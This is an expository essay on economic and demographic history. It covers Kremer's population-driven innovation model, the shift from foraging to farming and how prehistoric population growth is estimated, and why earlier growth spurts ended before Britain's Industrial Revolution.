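Tasmanians probably had better tools earlier in their history. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) lists bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, fishing spears and boomerangs among the things they likely lost over about 8,000 years. These losses contradict Kremer's simple model, in which small populations improve their technology very slowly but never lose it.

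However, small numbers may also explain the losses. In Henrich's model, people try to copy the most skilled person around them. Most do worse, but occasionally someone does better. In a large group, at least one learner is likely to match or surpass the person they copied, but in a small group often none does, and the skill declines from one generation to the next. *Demography*, a book chapter that reproduces this model as a computer simulation, explains that even simple skills may disappear when the number of learners falls below a critical level. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) concludes that larger populations have more inventors and lose fewer inventions by chance.

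We can add such losses to the simple model by subtracting a constant rate of loss $d$:

$$g_A = qL - d$$

Populations smaller than $d/q$ then lose technology, and larger ones gain it. Kremer mentions a version with losses in a footnote but thinks it matters little for the world as a whole.

The Tasmanian comparison is the one least affected by geography, but its facts are the most disputed. Critics question both the assumptions of Henrich's model and its fit with the archaeological record. Henrich replied to one critic, Read, in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, arguing that Read had misinterpreted the theory. The list of skills the Tasmanians lacked is also uncertain. Kremer includes fire-making, but whether Tasmanians could make fire is controversial, and Taylor re-examines the historical evidence in *The polemics of making fire in Tasmania*.

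### Why China did not industrialise first

The industrial revolution began in Britain, although China might seem the most likely place if more people produce more ideas. In 1750 China had about 225 million people, compared with 175 million in India and 140 million in Europe, according to the estimates Kremer uses.

Kremer replies that his equation describes groups of societies that can learn from each other, even if ideas spread very slowly. A country can use inventions from any society it has contact with, so its wealth need not depend on the size of its own population. China and Europe both belonged to the Old World, and the model only predicts that the Old World as a whole would advance faster than the Americas or Australia.

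Crowding might also make people poorer and therefore less inventive. Suppose that inventions per person are proportional to $y^{\delta}$, where $y$ is income per person. With land and technology held constant, income is proportional to $L^{-a}$, so total invention is proportional to

$$L \times L^{-a\delta} = L^{1-a\delta}$$

With $a = 1/3$, a larger population invents less in total only if $\delta$ is above 3, meaning that each person's inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income. If $\delta$ is 2, a country with twice as many people has an income per person 21 percent lower and each person invents 37 percent less, but the country still invents 26 percent more in total. If $a$ were 1/2 and $\delta$ were still 2, the drop in invention per person would exactly offset the larger population.

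Even if $\delta$ were above 3, the feedback would continue over time. When population grows in response to better technology, income per person stays about the same in the long run, and so does each person's inventiveness. A country can therefore invent less than a smaller, richer neighbour and still invent more than it did when its own population was smaller.

In Romer's model, however, growth depends on human capital, meaning education and training, and population size alone has no effect. He names China and India as countries whose large populations are no substitute for trade with the rest of the world. A society with too little human capital may do no research at all.

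These replies make the theory consistent with China's experience but limit what it can explain. The theory gives a reason to expect faster progress in the Old World but cannot predict which country would industrialise first. Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions may matter more than population for differences between countries or over short periods.

### Did farming come from having more inventors?

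*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* describes technological progress as extremely slow for almost all of the 200,000 years that modern humans have existed. We would expect this if a few million people produced few ideas. If population growth speeds up with population size as strongly as Kremer estimates from world population data, a population of 4 million would take about 24,000 years to double.

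The acceleration after people began to farm is harder to explain by population size alone. In Kremer's data, world population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 7 million in 4000 BCE, while its annual growth rate rose about fifteenfold, from 0.0045 percent to 0.07 percent. In the simple model, the growth rate would have less than doubled.

The population figures are very rough, but a gap this large suggests that something besides the number of inventors changed. Kremer suggests that farming in the Americas may have been one of a group of related inventions, each making the next easier. In the general equation, $\varphi$ would then have been unusually high for a time. The same may have happened in the Old World, but this explanation depends on what people invented as well as on the size of the population.

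## The change from foraging to farming

In Kremer's data, world population growth jumps after people began to farm, but the early totals are little better than guesses. Archaeologists have since estimated prehistoric growth from radiocarbon dates, skeletons and genes, and some of them see no lasting acceleration. Farming may have raised the growth rate permanently, or it may have caused a surge in each region that ended once the region filled up.

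### A slow change with many beginnings

People started farming independently in at least six to ten places, according to *Spread of the cycles*. These include the Fertile Crescent in the Middle East, northern China and Mesoamerica. People had often gathered the wild forms of crops long before they farmed them. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* describes foragers who collected wild cereals and occasionally cut them with sickles.

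The change from foraging to farming was probably gradual. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes it as a series of small steps, each giving people a little more control over their food plants. A wild cereal can become fully domesticated in fewer than ten human generations, but rice in China took as long as 5,000 years, as Bowles (2011) notes in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*. Many groups grew some of their food for long periods without coming to depend on farming.

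Farming then spread by both migration and imitation. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled three regions where it arrived mainly with migrants. In their model, the number of farmers $F$ depends partly on the number of foragers $H$:

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = rF\left(1-\frac{F}{K}\right) + \eta\,\delta_H HF - \delta_F HF$$

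The first term covers births, deaths and further immigration. When farmers are few, they increase at a rate close to $r$, and their growth falls to zero as they approach $K$, the largest number the region can support. Contact with farmers removes $\delta_H HF$ foragers a year through violence, disease or departure, and adds a share $\eta$ of that number to the farmers. The last term is the farmers' losses from contact.

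The table gives average results from the versions of the model that best matched 229 radiocarbon dates.

| Region | Farming arrived, approximately | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 7,600 years ago | 175 | 341 |
| Denmark | 6,000 years ago | 458 | 735 |
| Kyushu, Japan | 3,000 years ago | 417 | 523 |

In more than half of the Danish simulations, some foragers remained at the end of the period. Even where migrants brought a complete farming system, foraging lasted for centuries.

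### Why people began to farm

After almost 200,000 years of foraging, people on several continents took up farming within a few thousand years of one another, though they had no contact.

A change in climate is the simplest explanation for the timing. About 11,700 years ago, the rapid climate swings of the last ice age died down. The world also became warmer and wetter, and the air contained more carbon dioxide, all of which favoured farming, according to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*. But climate alone doesn't explain why people in many suitable places kept foraging for thousands of years more.

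Population pressure is another explanation. Foragers take the easiest food first, so as their numbers grow, each extra hour of foraging brings in less. An extra hour of farming brings in about as much as the last while there is still land to clear, so above a certain population density, people get more food by spending some of their time farming. Eastern North America fits this account. Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel used more than 3,500 radiocarbon dates to reconstruct the population there (Archaeology, *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication*, 2016). It nearly doubled around 6,900 years ago and kept growing rapidly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before the first known domesticated plants in the region.

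The economist Andrea Matranga emphasises seasonality. Changes in the Earth's orbit made the seasons more extreme around the end of the ice age, so wild food became plentiful for part of the year and scarce for the rest. Foragers could survive the lean months by storing food, but only if they stayed near their stores. Once they had settled, planting crops was a smaller step. Matranga finds that people were more likely to invent or adopt farming in places with stronger seasons.

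Farmers also need some assurance that they will keep their harvest. Mobile foragers probably shared most of their food, so anyone who cleared and planted a field would have given away much of the crop. Private ownership would have solved this, but it was hard to enforce over wild animals and scattered plants. WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) describes the economist Samuel Bowles's theory that farming and property are connected in this way. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* describes a later model in which property rights, small groups and conservatism all affected where farming emerged.

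These accounts are compatible. A milder climate could have allowed foragers to multiply until farming became worthwhile, and customs of ownership could then have determined which groups tried it.

### How archaeologists estimate prehistoric growth

Radiocarbon dating gives the age of charcoal, bones and seeds. Larger populations leave more of these remains, so archaeologists use the number of dated remains from each period as a rough measure of population. They spread each date over its range of possible years, add up the results for each year, and measure how fast the total rises over time.

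Older remains have had more time to decay, which makes early populations look too small and growth look too fast. Researchers correct for this loss with an estimated formula. The curve that converts radiocarbon measurements into calendar years can create false peaks, and excavators study some periods more than others. Farmers with permanent houses may also leave more datable material per person than mobile foragers do. If so, the arrival of farming would look like population growth even if the number of people stayed the same.

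Cemeteries provide evidence about births. Researchers often calculate the index

$$P = \frac{\text{deaths between ages 5 and 19}}{\text{all deaths from age 5}}$$

A growing population has relatively many children, so a larger share of its dead are young. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* reports that $P$ predicts both growth and fertility well, but also examines how mortality and chance affect such ratios in small samples. A cemetery may also leave out some of the dead. Even a perfect estimate of fertility would not give the growth rate, because growth also depends on how many people die.

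Large populations keep more genetic variety than small ones, so geneticists can estimate past population sizes from the variety in living people. Migration complicates these estimates, because if newcomers replaced a region's earlier inhabitants, the genes of living people carry little information about how many people the region used to hold. Genetic studies of farming have produced contradictory results, and some date the main population expansions to before farming began.

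### More births, but the same long-run growth

The archaeologist Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared skeletons from 200 cemeteries and concluded that fertility rose abruptly when people began to farm. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports his estimate that births per woman rose from 4.5 to 10 in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. Women in settled communities no longer had to carry small children from camp to camp. According to *Bone spoons for prehistoric babies*, they also ate more high-energy cereals and breastfed for a shorter time. These changes probably allowed them to have children closer together.

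If survival had stayed the same and a generation lasted 25 years, the increase in births in the Levant would have added about 3 percentage points to annual population growth. The population would then have grown more than twentyfold in a century. Such growth could not have lasted, so either deaths rose too or the estimate of ten births is too high.

In Bocquet-Appel's theory, population first grows by 1 to 2 percent a year. Then more people die, especially infants, until deaths match births and growth stops. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* lists new diseases, contamination by faeces, reduced breastfeeding, poorer diets and harder work among the causes. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found evidence from both European cemeteries and radiocarbon dates that population grew faster after farming began.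 These two kinds of evidence have different biases, so their agreement is good support for an initial surge.

The main challenge comes from *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015), which analysed 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041 percent a year after correcting for decayed remains (0.053 percent without the correction), doubling about every 1,700 years. An earlier study had found a similar long-run rate in Europe during a period when people there were adopting or already practising farming. Zahid and colleagues conclude that farming did not raise long-run population growth, and suggest that climate or human biology kept the rate similar everywhere.

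Wyoming and Colorado may be unusual, because people had reached the Americas fairly recently and still had empty land to fill. But Australian foragers, whose ancestors had arrived tens of thousands of years earlier, also increased by about 0.04 percent a year over the last 5,000 years. In the commentary *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, Bettinger (2016) calls the American results compelling.

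Very small changes in births or deaths can produce these growth rates. Zahid and colleagues calculate that, at the death rates of modern foragers, women needed an average of 4.11 births each to sustain growth of 0.04 percent a year. At 4.15 births, the population would have grown twice as fast. If farming raised fertility by even one birth per woman for thousands of years, deaths must have risen almost exactly as much.

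Bocquet-Appel's surge and Zahid and colleagues' long-run rate could both be correct, because a short surge is consistent with a low long-run average. If a population grows by 1 percent a year for 200 years after farming arrives and then stays constant for 4,800 years, it becomes about seven times as large, but its growth over the whole 5,000 years averages only 0.04 percent a year.

### What the radiocarbon rate measures

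Anthropologists have recorded much faster growth among modern foragers. The Agta of the Philippines grew by 1.4 percent a year between 1950 and 1965, and the Ache of Paraguay by 2 percent between 1930 and 1970. At 1 percent a year, 100 people would become several billion in less than 2,000 years, so no group can have grown this fast for long.

In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) try to reconcile the two sets of figures. They use tax records from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries of the Sámi, who lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering in northern Scandinavia. The records show population growth of 1 to 3 percent a year, interrupted by crashes. One crash followed a war, and others coincided with complaints about scarce game, hunger and poverty.

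They then simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, and generated the radiocarbon dates it would have left. The dates mostly missed these swings but did capture slow changes in average population, which followed the amount of wild food the land produced. Tallavaara and Jørgensen conclude that the radiocarbon method measures changes in how many people the land could support, and gives little information about births and deaths.

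This criticism undermines the calculation of births per woman more than the comparison of long-run growth. If foragers and farmers had the same radiocarbon growth rate, the number of people their land could support rose equally fast. But the causes may have differed. Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue that forager populations can grow in the long run only if nature provides more food. Farmers could clear more fields and improve their crops. The same 0.04 percent growth could therefore have come from a better climate in Wyoming and from people's own efforts in Europe.

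### Booms and busts after farming arrived

Many regional studies support the idea that population surged and then declined. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* reports that between about 9,000 and 5,000 years ago, population in most regions boomed after the first farmers arrived and declined within a few hundred years. Further booms and busts followed into the Bronze Age, but the overall trend was upward.

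*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates to show that the population of the central Mediterranean grew from 8,100 years ago to a peak around 7,500 years ago, then declined for about a thousand years. Radiocarbon dates from part of northern China suggest that the population there grew from about 8,000 to 7,600 years ago and declined from about 7,400 to 6,400 years ago. Rapid growth resumed later, and *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* describes the number of Chinese sites as rising almost exponentially over the Neolithic as a whole.

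The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* finds that population in southeastern Europe fell much later than Bocquet-Appel's theory implies, and that in central Europe and southern Scandinavia it did not fall steeply after increasing. Population rose again around 5,000 years ago as people adopted wheels, wagons and better ploughing.

The size of the booms is also uncertain. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* reports that most regional growth rates in Europe stayed below 0.5 percent a year, less than Bocquet-Appel's 1 to 2 percent. Estimates for Kyushu are higher, at about 2 percent a year starting roughly a century after the first evidence of rice farming. But *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* notes that this growth was measured over a short period,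 so it is not directly comparable with estimates from longer ones.

Migration can also make farming seem to have increased population growth more than it did, because it can raise a region's growth rate without itself adding to the world's population. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues needed local growth rates above 3.5 percent a year to fit some of the data from Iberia and Denmark. They consider such rates too high for births alone, so they infer that more farmers arrived from elsewhere.

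### Were the first farmers better off?

It is not easy to see why people adopted farming, because it seems to have produced less food per hour of work than foraging. Bowles compared the two using data on recent foragers and on farmers who used only hand tools. He counted the time people spent growing and processing food, and allowed for grain that they lost in storage or saved as seed. Farming gave an average of 1,041 kilocalories per hour of work, compared with 1,662 for foraging.

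Farmers also had to wait for the harvest and depended on fewer kinds of food. Adjusting for these disadvantages lowers their estimated returns from 63 percent to about 58 percent of the foragers'. The exact gap is uncertain because the figures for foragers vary widely and come from few societies. The difference is clearly significant in one statistical test and just short of the usual threshold in another.

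Most of the biases that Bowles identified make early farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and improved crops. In one comparison, 76 percent of harvested domesticated einkorn, an early wheat, was edible, but only 46 percent of wild einkorn was. Recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the best of it. But the first farmers had more land available, so Bowles raised all the farming yields by 8 percent.

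People could still benefit from farming a little, because a few hours spent on crops would replace only their least rewarding hours of foraging, which might have brought in less than the average hour of farming. This explains why many groups planted some crops, but not why they came to depend on them, because the remaining hours of foraging would have been the most rewarding.

Bowles suggests that farming spread because farmers had more surviving children or won more conflicts, even if their work was harder. Farming produced more food per hectare, and settled parents could raise children with less effort. In Malthusian terms, settled life may have lowered the income at which births balanced deaths. Population would then have grown while people became poorer.

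Skeletons provide some support for this, since the first farmers in many regions were shorter and less healthy than foragers. But Bowles warned in New Scientist (2011) that their poor health may have come from living close to each other and to their animals, so height and disease don't reliably show how much food people had. Still, the skeletons and the low returns to labour together make it unlikely that a typical early farmer lived better than a forager. Farming supported far more people, and their numbers helped farming groups displace their neighbours.

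### A temporary surge or a lasting rise?

A series of short regional surges can look like steady growth in world population. Suppose that at any given time, 4 percent of the world's people live in regions where population grows by 1 percent a year, while population everywhere else is constant. World population then grows by 0.04 percent a year. Farming took thousands of years to spread from the Middle East to places such as Denmark, so surges in different regions could have kept world population growing long after the first regions had filled up.

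This process would eventually have run out of new regions. For growth to continue, people also had to find ways for each region to support more of them, such as the wheel and better ploughing. The upward trend across Europe's booms and busts suggests that they did. The regional evidence therefore fits an initial surge followed by slower growth, limited by a ceiling that rose as technology improved, rather than a permanent shift to growth of 1 or 2 percent a year.

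It is harder to tell whether farming caused a lasting rise in the much lower world growth rate. If 4 million people lived in 10,000 BCE and 1 billion in 1800, population grew by an average of 0.047 percent a year. That is far above Hanson's estimate of about 0.0003 percent for the foraging era, but close to the rate that Zahid and colleagues found among foragers after the ice age. The warmer climate may have caused part of the acceleration that Kremer and Hanson attribute to farming, although wild food could hardly have fed a billion people.

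The population declines are well documented in several regions, but researchers have mostly inferred, rather than observed, that farmers had run out of good land. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues, for example, assume the ceiling $K$ in their model, and the period they analysed ends when farmers appear to reach it. Climate, disease, war and emigration could all produce similar declines. *Demographic dynamics between 5500 and 3500 calBP* compares booms and declines in central Europe with changes in winter temperatures. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin*, published in 2026, links a break in the local population to a wider decline in northwestern Europe, where people stopped building large stone tombs around 5,000 years ago for reasons that are still unknown. Better farming methods could have raised a limit set by land, but they would have helped much less against an epidemic or a war.

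## The Industrial Revolution, and why earlier growth spurts ended

Populations continued to boom and decline long after people took up farming, and some later societies also grew richer for a century or more before their incomes stopped rising. Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, calls these periods efflorescences, or flowerings. Bouscasse and colleagues list ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch golden age among the examples. British incomes grew no faster in the eighteenth century than Dutch incomes had a century earlier, but British incomes kept rising.

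### Song China and the Dutch Republic

The Song dynasty ruled all or part of China from 960 to 1279. Farmers planted faster-ripening rice, merchants used paper money, and ironmakers burned coal as well as charcoal. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated that they produced about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, though other historians dispute the figure.

The Dutch golden age lasted from about the 1580s, when the northern provinces were breaking away from Spain, to the 1670s. The Dutch heated their homes and workshops with peat, used windmills to saw timber and drain land, and bought much of their grain from the Baltic. Importing grain let more people work in industry and trade.

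Angus Maddison estimated income and population for both countries. The growth rates in the table follow from his figures.

| | China, 960 to 1280 | Netherlands, 1500 to 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in 1990 dollars | 450 to 600 | 761 to 2,130 |
| Population | 55 million to 100 million | 0.95 million to 1.9 million |
| Growth of income per person | 0.09 percent a year | 0.5 percent a year |
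| Growth of population | 0.19 percent a year | 0.35 percent a year |
| Growth of total output | 0.28 percent a year | 0.9 percent a year |

These figures are rough. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, points out that Maddison's estimates for the period before 1870 include a lot of guesswork and cover only a few dates. His newer estimates with Hanhui Guan and David Li show Chinese income already high in the late tenth century, with ups and downs but no lasting rise afterwards. If these estimates are right, the Song boom mostly increased the population, as the Malthusian model predicts.

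The two spurts also ended differently. Growth in total output nearly stopped in the Netherlands, but in China only growth in income per person stopped. In Maddison's series, Chinese income per person was still 600 dollars in 1820, but the population had grown to 381 million, so total output had grown by about 0.25 percent a year since 1280, almost as fast as under the Song. Dutch income per person fell by 14 percent between 1700 and 1820 while population rose by 23 percent, so total output grew by only about 6 percent in 120 years.

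### Why the spurts ended

Population growth could account for much of the fall in Dutch income. Based on estimates of the effect of crowding in England, a 23 percent larger population would reduce income by 10 to 13 percent, which is most of the Dutch decline. The true effect was probably smaller because the Dutch could import food. But crowding doesn't explain why Dutch productivity stopped rising fast enough to offset this effect.

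War and disease may also have ended earlier growth spurts. Caprettini (2025) writes in *Nobel Prize in Economics* that efflorescences never lasted more than a few generations before wars, epidemics and natural disasters wiped out the gains. The Song lost northern China to the Jurchen in 1127 and the rest to the Mongols by 1279. French troops occupied much of the Dutch Republic in 1672. But the southern Song economy prospered for more than a century after the loss of the north, and the Dutch Republic survived until 1795. Britain also fought many wars in the eighteenth century and kept growing. Disease is an even less complete explanation, because the plague reduced total output in England but raised the wages of the survivors.

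Such setbacks may matter more in combination. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, separate the years in which an economy grows from those in which it shrinks. If income rises in a share $p$ of all years, the average growth rate is approximately

$$g = p\,r_{+} - (1-p)\,r_{-}$$

where $r_{+}$ is the average growth rate in good years and $r_{-}$ is the average rate of decline in bad ones. Suppose that an economy grows by 3 percent in half of all years and shrinks by 3 percent in the other half. It makes no progress. If it instead grows by 2 percent in 85 percent of years and shrinks by 1.5 percent in the rest, it averages about 1.5 percent a year, even though its good years have become worse.

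Using annual data that begin in the thirteenth century, Broadberry and Wallis find that economies improved their long-run performance mainly by shrinking less often and less severely, while growth in good years typically slowed. In a 2017 version of the paper, the direct causes they name include less warfare and changes in technology, population and the structure of the economy. They treat institutional change as the underlying cause. The 2025 version lists stabilisation policy in place of warfare.

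If this is correct, part of the modern acceleration was limited by the number of bad years there were to eliminate. In the example, eliminating them all would raise average growth only from 1.5 to 2 percent. Growth could then level off without any input falling behind, contrary to the third premise of the sceptical argument. But this account does not explain growth in the good years, and the reduction in shrinking could have either political or technological causes.

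The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, offers a reason why technological progress used to stop. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) summarises his argument. Mokyr distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, such as recipes and working instructions, from propositional knowledge, which explains why something works. Before the Industrial Revolution, people mostly had recipes without explanations. They could copy an invention but had little idea how to improve it or where else it might work. Some also wasted effort on projects that better theory would have ruled out, such as perpetual motion machines.

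Mokyr's argument fits the slow growth of income in England and Sweden between 1300 and 1700, despite windmills and the printing press. It is less convincing for China after the Song, where farmers learned to feed nearly four times as many people without modern science. Trial and error could evidently keep raising output for centuries. The argument explains why progress stayed slow better than it explains why progress stopped at a particular date.

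### How fast British output grew

In *Why and where did modern economic growth begin?*, Goldstone (2015) follows the historian Peer Vries in seeking to explain why growth in income per person sped up and stayed higher in Britain between 1700 and 1900, as people adopted innovations in energy, materials, transport, production and government. A boom in cotton and iron alone would not have been enough.

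Older estimates made the acceleration look abrupt. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole calculated that total British output grew by about 2 percent a year between 1780 and 1801 and by about 3 percent between 1801 and 1831. In the 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that such estimates gave too much weight to the few industries that were growing fastest. The weights matter because an industry that grows by 10 percent a year adds 1.5 percentage points to total growth if it makes up 15 percent of the economy, but only 0.5 points if it makes up 5 percent.

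Crafts's revised growth rates were about 1.3 percent a year for 1780 to 1801 and 2 percent for 1801 to 1831. Most of this growth supported a larger population, and output per person grew only about 0.3 and 0.5 percent a year, respectively. The revision also implied that Britain was already fairly rich in the mid-eighteenth century, because slower growth to the same final level requires a higher starting point. Some of the growth historians had assigned to the Industrial Revolution must therefore have happened earlier.

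In a 2015 book, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues found that output per person grew by about 0.2 percent a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48 percent in Britain between 1700 and 1870. The growth before 1700 came in bursts, especially after the Black Death and in the late seventeenth century.

Britain's income grew by an average of 0.48 percent a year during industrialisation, a rate at which income takes about 145 years to double. This growth was not exceptional, as Maddison's rate for the Netherlands between 1500 and 1700 is close to it. Over the last 200 years as a whole, however, the Nobel Prize background paper puts growth in Britain and Sweden at around 1.5 percent a year, which doubles income about every 46 years. Growth took several generations to rise from the first rate to the second.

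### Productivity from 1250 to 1870

Output per person can rise just because a plague leaves more land for each survivor. To find out when technology and organisation began to improve, Bouscasse and colleagues estimated total factor productivity, which is output per unit of land, labour and other measured inputs together. They started with the relation between wages and population:

$$\ln W = \text{constant} + \ln A - a \ln L$$

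$W$ is the real wage, and $A$ is productivity (called technology in the Malthusian model above). They estimated the effect of crowding, $a = 0.70$, from the Black Death. Using this value, they count any change in wages that population cannot explain as a change in productivity.

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If productivity had not changed, this much population growth would have cut wages by more than half. Wages rose instead, so by this simple method, productivity must have more than doubled.

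The method attributes everything except crowding to productivity, so Bouscasse and colleagues built fuller versions, first adding capital (buildings, tools and machines) and then allowing land to become less important after 1760. The table shows productivity growth in percent per decade, with 95 percent ranges in brackets.

| Version of the model | Before about 1600 | About 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
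|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 10) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| Capital added | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| Capital added, land becomes less important | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

All three versions show growth beginning around 1600, but their estimates for the Industrial Revolution differ. Productivity growth after 1810 is almost 2 percent a year in the simplest version and about 0.5 percent in the fullest. In the fullest version, much of the remaining growth in output comes from the declining role of land.

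Bouscasse and colleagues measured that decline using the price of land. Rents rose only modestly while the numbers of workers and machines grew rapidly. If land had stayed equally important, competition for it should have pushed rents up steeply. From this they estimate that a 10 percent increase in land would have raised output by about 5.3 percent before 1760 but by only 2.8 percent in 1860, which corresponds to a fall in the exponent on land in their model from 0.54 to 0.29.

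The date of 1600 is less certain than the table suggests. The simplest version gives a 59 percent chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it began before 1680. The fuller versions favour 1600 more strongly. Other evidence also supports a start around 1600. The share of English workers in agriculture began a long decline around then, and output per worker began to rise in agriculture, industry and services at about the same time.

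Bouscasse and colleagues changed their estimated rates as they revised their work. In an earlier draft, they estimated 3 percent per decade for 1600 to 1760 and 6 percent for 1770 to 1860. In the published article, they get the same rates if they assume that people worked more days a year over time, as Humphries and Weisdorf estimate.

A larger disagreement concerns Gregory Clark's productivity series, which combines changes in wages, rents and the return on capital. It shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it rose by 95 percent between 1500 and 1850. They trace part of the gap to an error in Clark's 2010 series that creates a false drop of about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that productivity in English agriculture alone rose by 162 percent between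 1500 and 1850, so Clark's series is probably wrong.

The output and productivity figures also seem to conflict. Broadberry and Campbell's team find output growth from 1270, while Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth before 1600. Income gains after the plague explain some of the difference. But population had recovered by 1600, so the plague cannot explain gains that lasted beyond then.

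### Why wages lagged behind output

Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising. In some wage series, this stagnation continues for a few decades into the nineteenth century. Economists call it Engels' Pause after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that the owners of capital were taking nearly all the gains from industry.

Bouscasse and colleagues offer a Malthusian explanation instead. Population grew by an average of 10.4 percent per decade between 1740 and 1860, and the extra workers held down wages as long as land remained important. Allen reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He treats population growth as a necessary condition for the pause, but also finds that capital accumulated too slowly to employ the additional workers at higher wages.

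Daily wages also understate the rise in annual incomes if people worked more days each year. With the extra working days included, the model of Bouscasse and colleagues reproduces most of the population growth after 1740, because higher annual incomes supported larger families. But the welfare of workers who gave up free days to earn more rose less than their incomes did.

As land lost importance, the pressure on wages eased. If productivity grew by 6 percent per decade, wages would eventually settle at four times their no-growth level with land at its pre-industrial importance, and at about 18 times with land at its 1860 importance. England was therefore escaping the Malthusian limit on income before its birth rate fell. But wages would have taken a very long time to reach the higher level, and by 1860 they were less than a fifth of it.

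### What a start around 1600 rules out

By the simplest estimates of Bouscasse and colleagues, British productivity rose 34 percent between 1600 and 1680, before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. It grew 3.2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1640, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810, with no large jump after the revolution. A popular explanation of British growth nevertheless begins with the revolution, which increased Parliament's power over the Crown. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that this made property more secure and encouraged investment. The political settlement may still have helped keep growth going.

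Several earlier changes fit the timing better. Henry VIII confiscated and sold the land of the monasteries in the 1530s and 1540s. Printing had made books cheaper, and literacy rose during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Trade also expanded rapidly, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Since all these changes happened within a few generations, their dates alone cannot show which of them mattered.

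Early growth may also have helped cause later growth. Allen argues that seventeenth-century expansion left Britain with high wages and a large coal industry. A machine that saved labour by burning coal was therefore more profitable in Britain than in countries where wages were low and fuel was expensive. On this view, inventors developed the spinning jenny and the steam engine in Britain because these machines were profitable there first, and ordinary commercial growth led to a much greater change in production.

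### What could make growth last

In Mokyr's account, growth lasts when science and practice improve each other. From the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, researchers increasingly insisted on precise measurement and repeatable experiments. Knowledge of atmospheric pressure and vacuums then helped engineers improve the steam engine, and knowing how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron helped steelmakers. The Nobel Prize background paper adds two conditions from his work: Britain had many craftsmen who could turn designs into working products, and groups that stood to lose from new technology could not easily block it.

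Goldstone's explanation overlaps with Mokyr's but gives energy a larger role. He attributes modern growth to experimental science, a culture of educated craftsmen and entrepreneurs, and engines powered by fossil fuels. He concludes that only Britain developed this combination and that it was unlikely to have arisen anywhere else. With only one independent case, we cannot tell how unlikely it was.

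Coal mattered because most earlier fuel and power came from land. A town that needed more heat had to cut more wood, and a farmer who wanted another horse needed land to feed it. Burning coal let the British use more energy without giving up fields. Coal is the usual explanation for the falling importance of land, but the rent data do not prove it, because imported grain and cotton would also have reduced demand for English land.

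Hansen and Prescott's *Malthus to Solow* (2002) explains the escape from land without any change in the pace of invention. Producers in the model can choose between two technologies:

$$Y_1 = A_1 K^{b}L^{c}X^{1-b-c}, \qquad Y_2 = A_2 K^{d}L^{1-d}$$

$K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $X$ is land. The first technology represents traditional farming and crafts, and the second modern industry, which needs no land. Both improve at constant rates, but at first $A_2$ is so low that nobody can make a profit with the second technology. Because Malthusian population growth holds down wages, the second technology eventually improves enough to be profitable. People then move into it, and population growth no longer lowers wages, because doubling both workers and machines doubles output.

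Suppose a worker can produce 10 units by traditional methods and only 5 by modern ones, and modern methods improve by 1 percent a year. For 70 years, nobody uses the modern methods, so their progress doesn't affect output. Growth then starts to speed up as workers switch, and its rate levels off when nearly everyone has switched. Growth can therefore accelerate sharply even if technology improves no faster than before. However, the model assumes that the unused technology steadily improves, without explaining who was improving it or why.

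Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) makes education the central mechanism. It combines two relationships:

$$g_A = f(e, L), \qquad e = h(g_A)$$

Technology improves faster when people have more education, $e$, or when the population, $L$, is larger. Parents invest more in education when technology changes quickly, because schooling helps their children adapt. When technology changes slowly, the benefit is too small to justify schooling, so parents provide none. As the population grows, technological progress gradually speeds up until education becomes worthwhile. Education then makes progress faster still, which raises the demand for education again.

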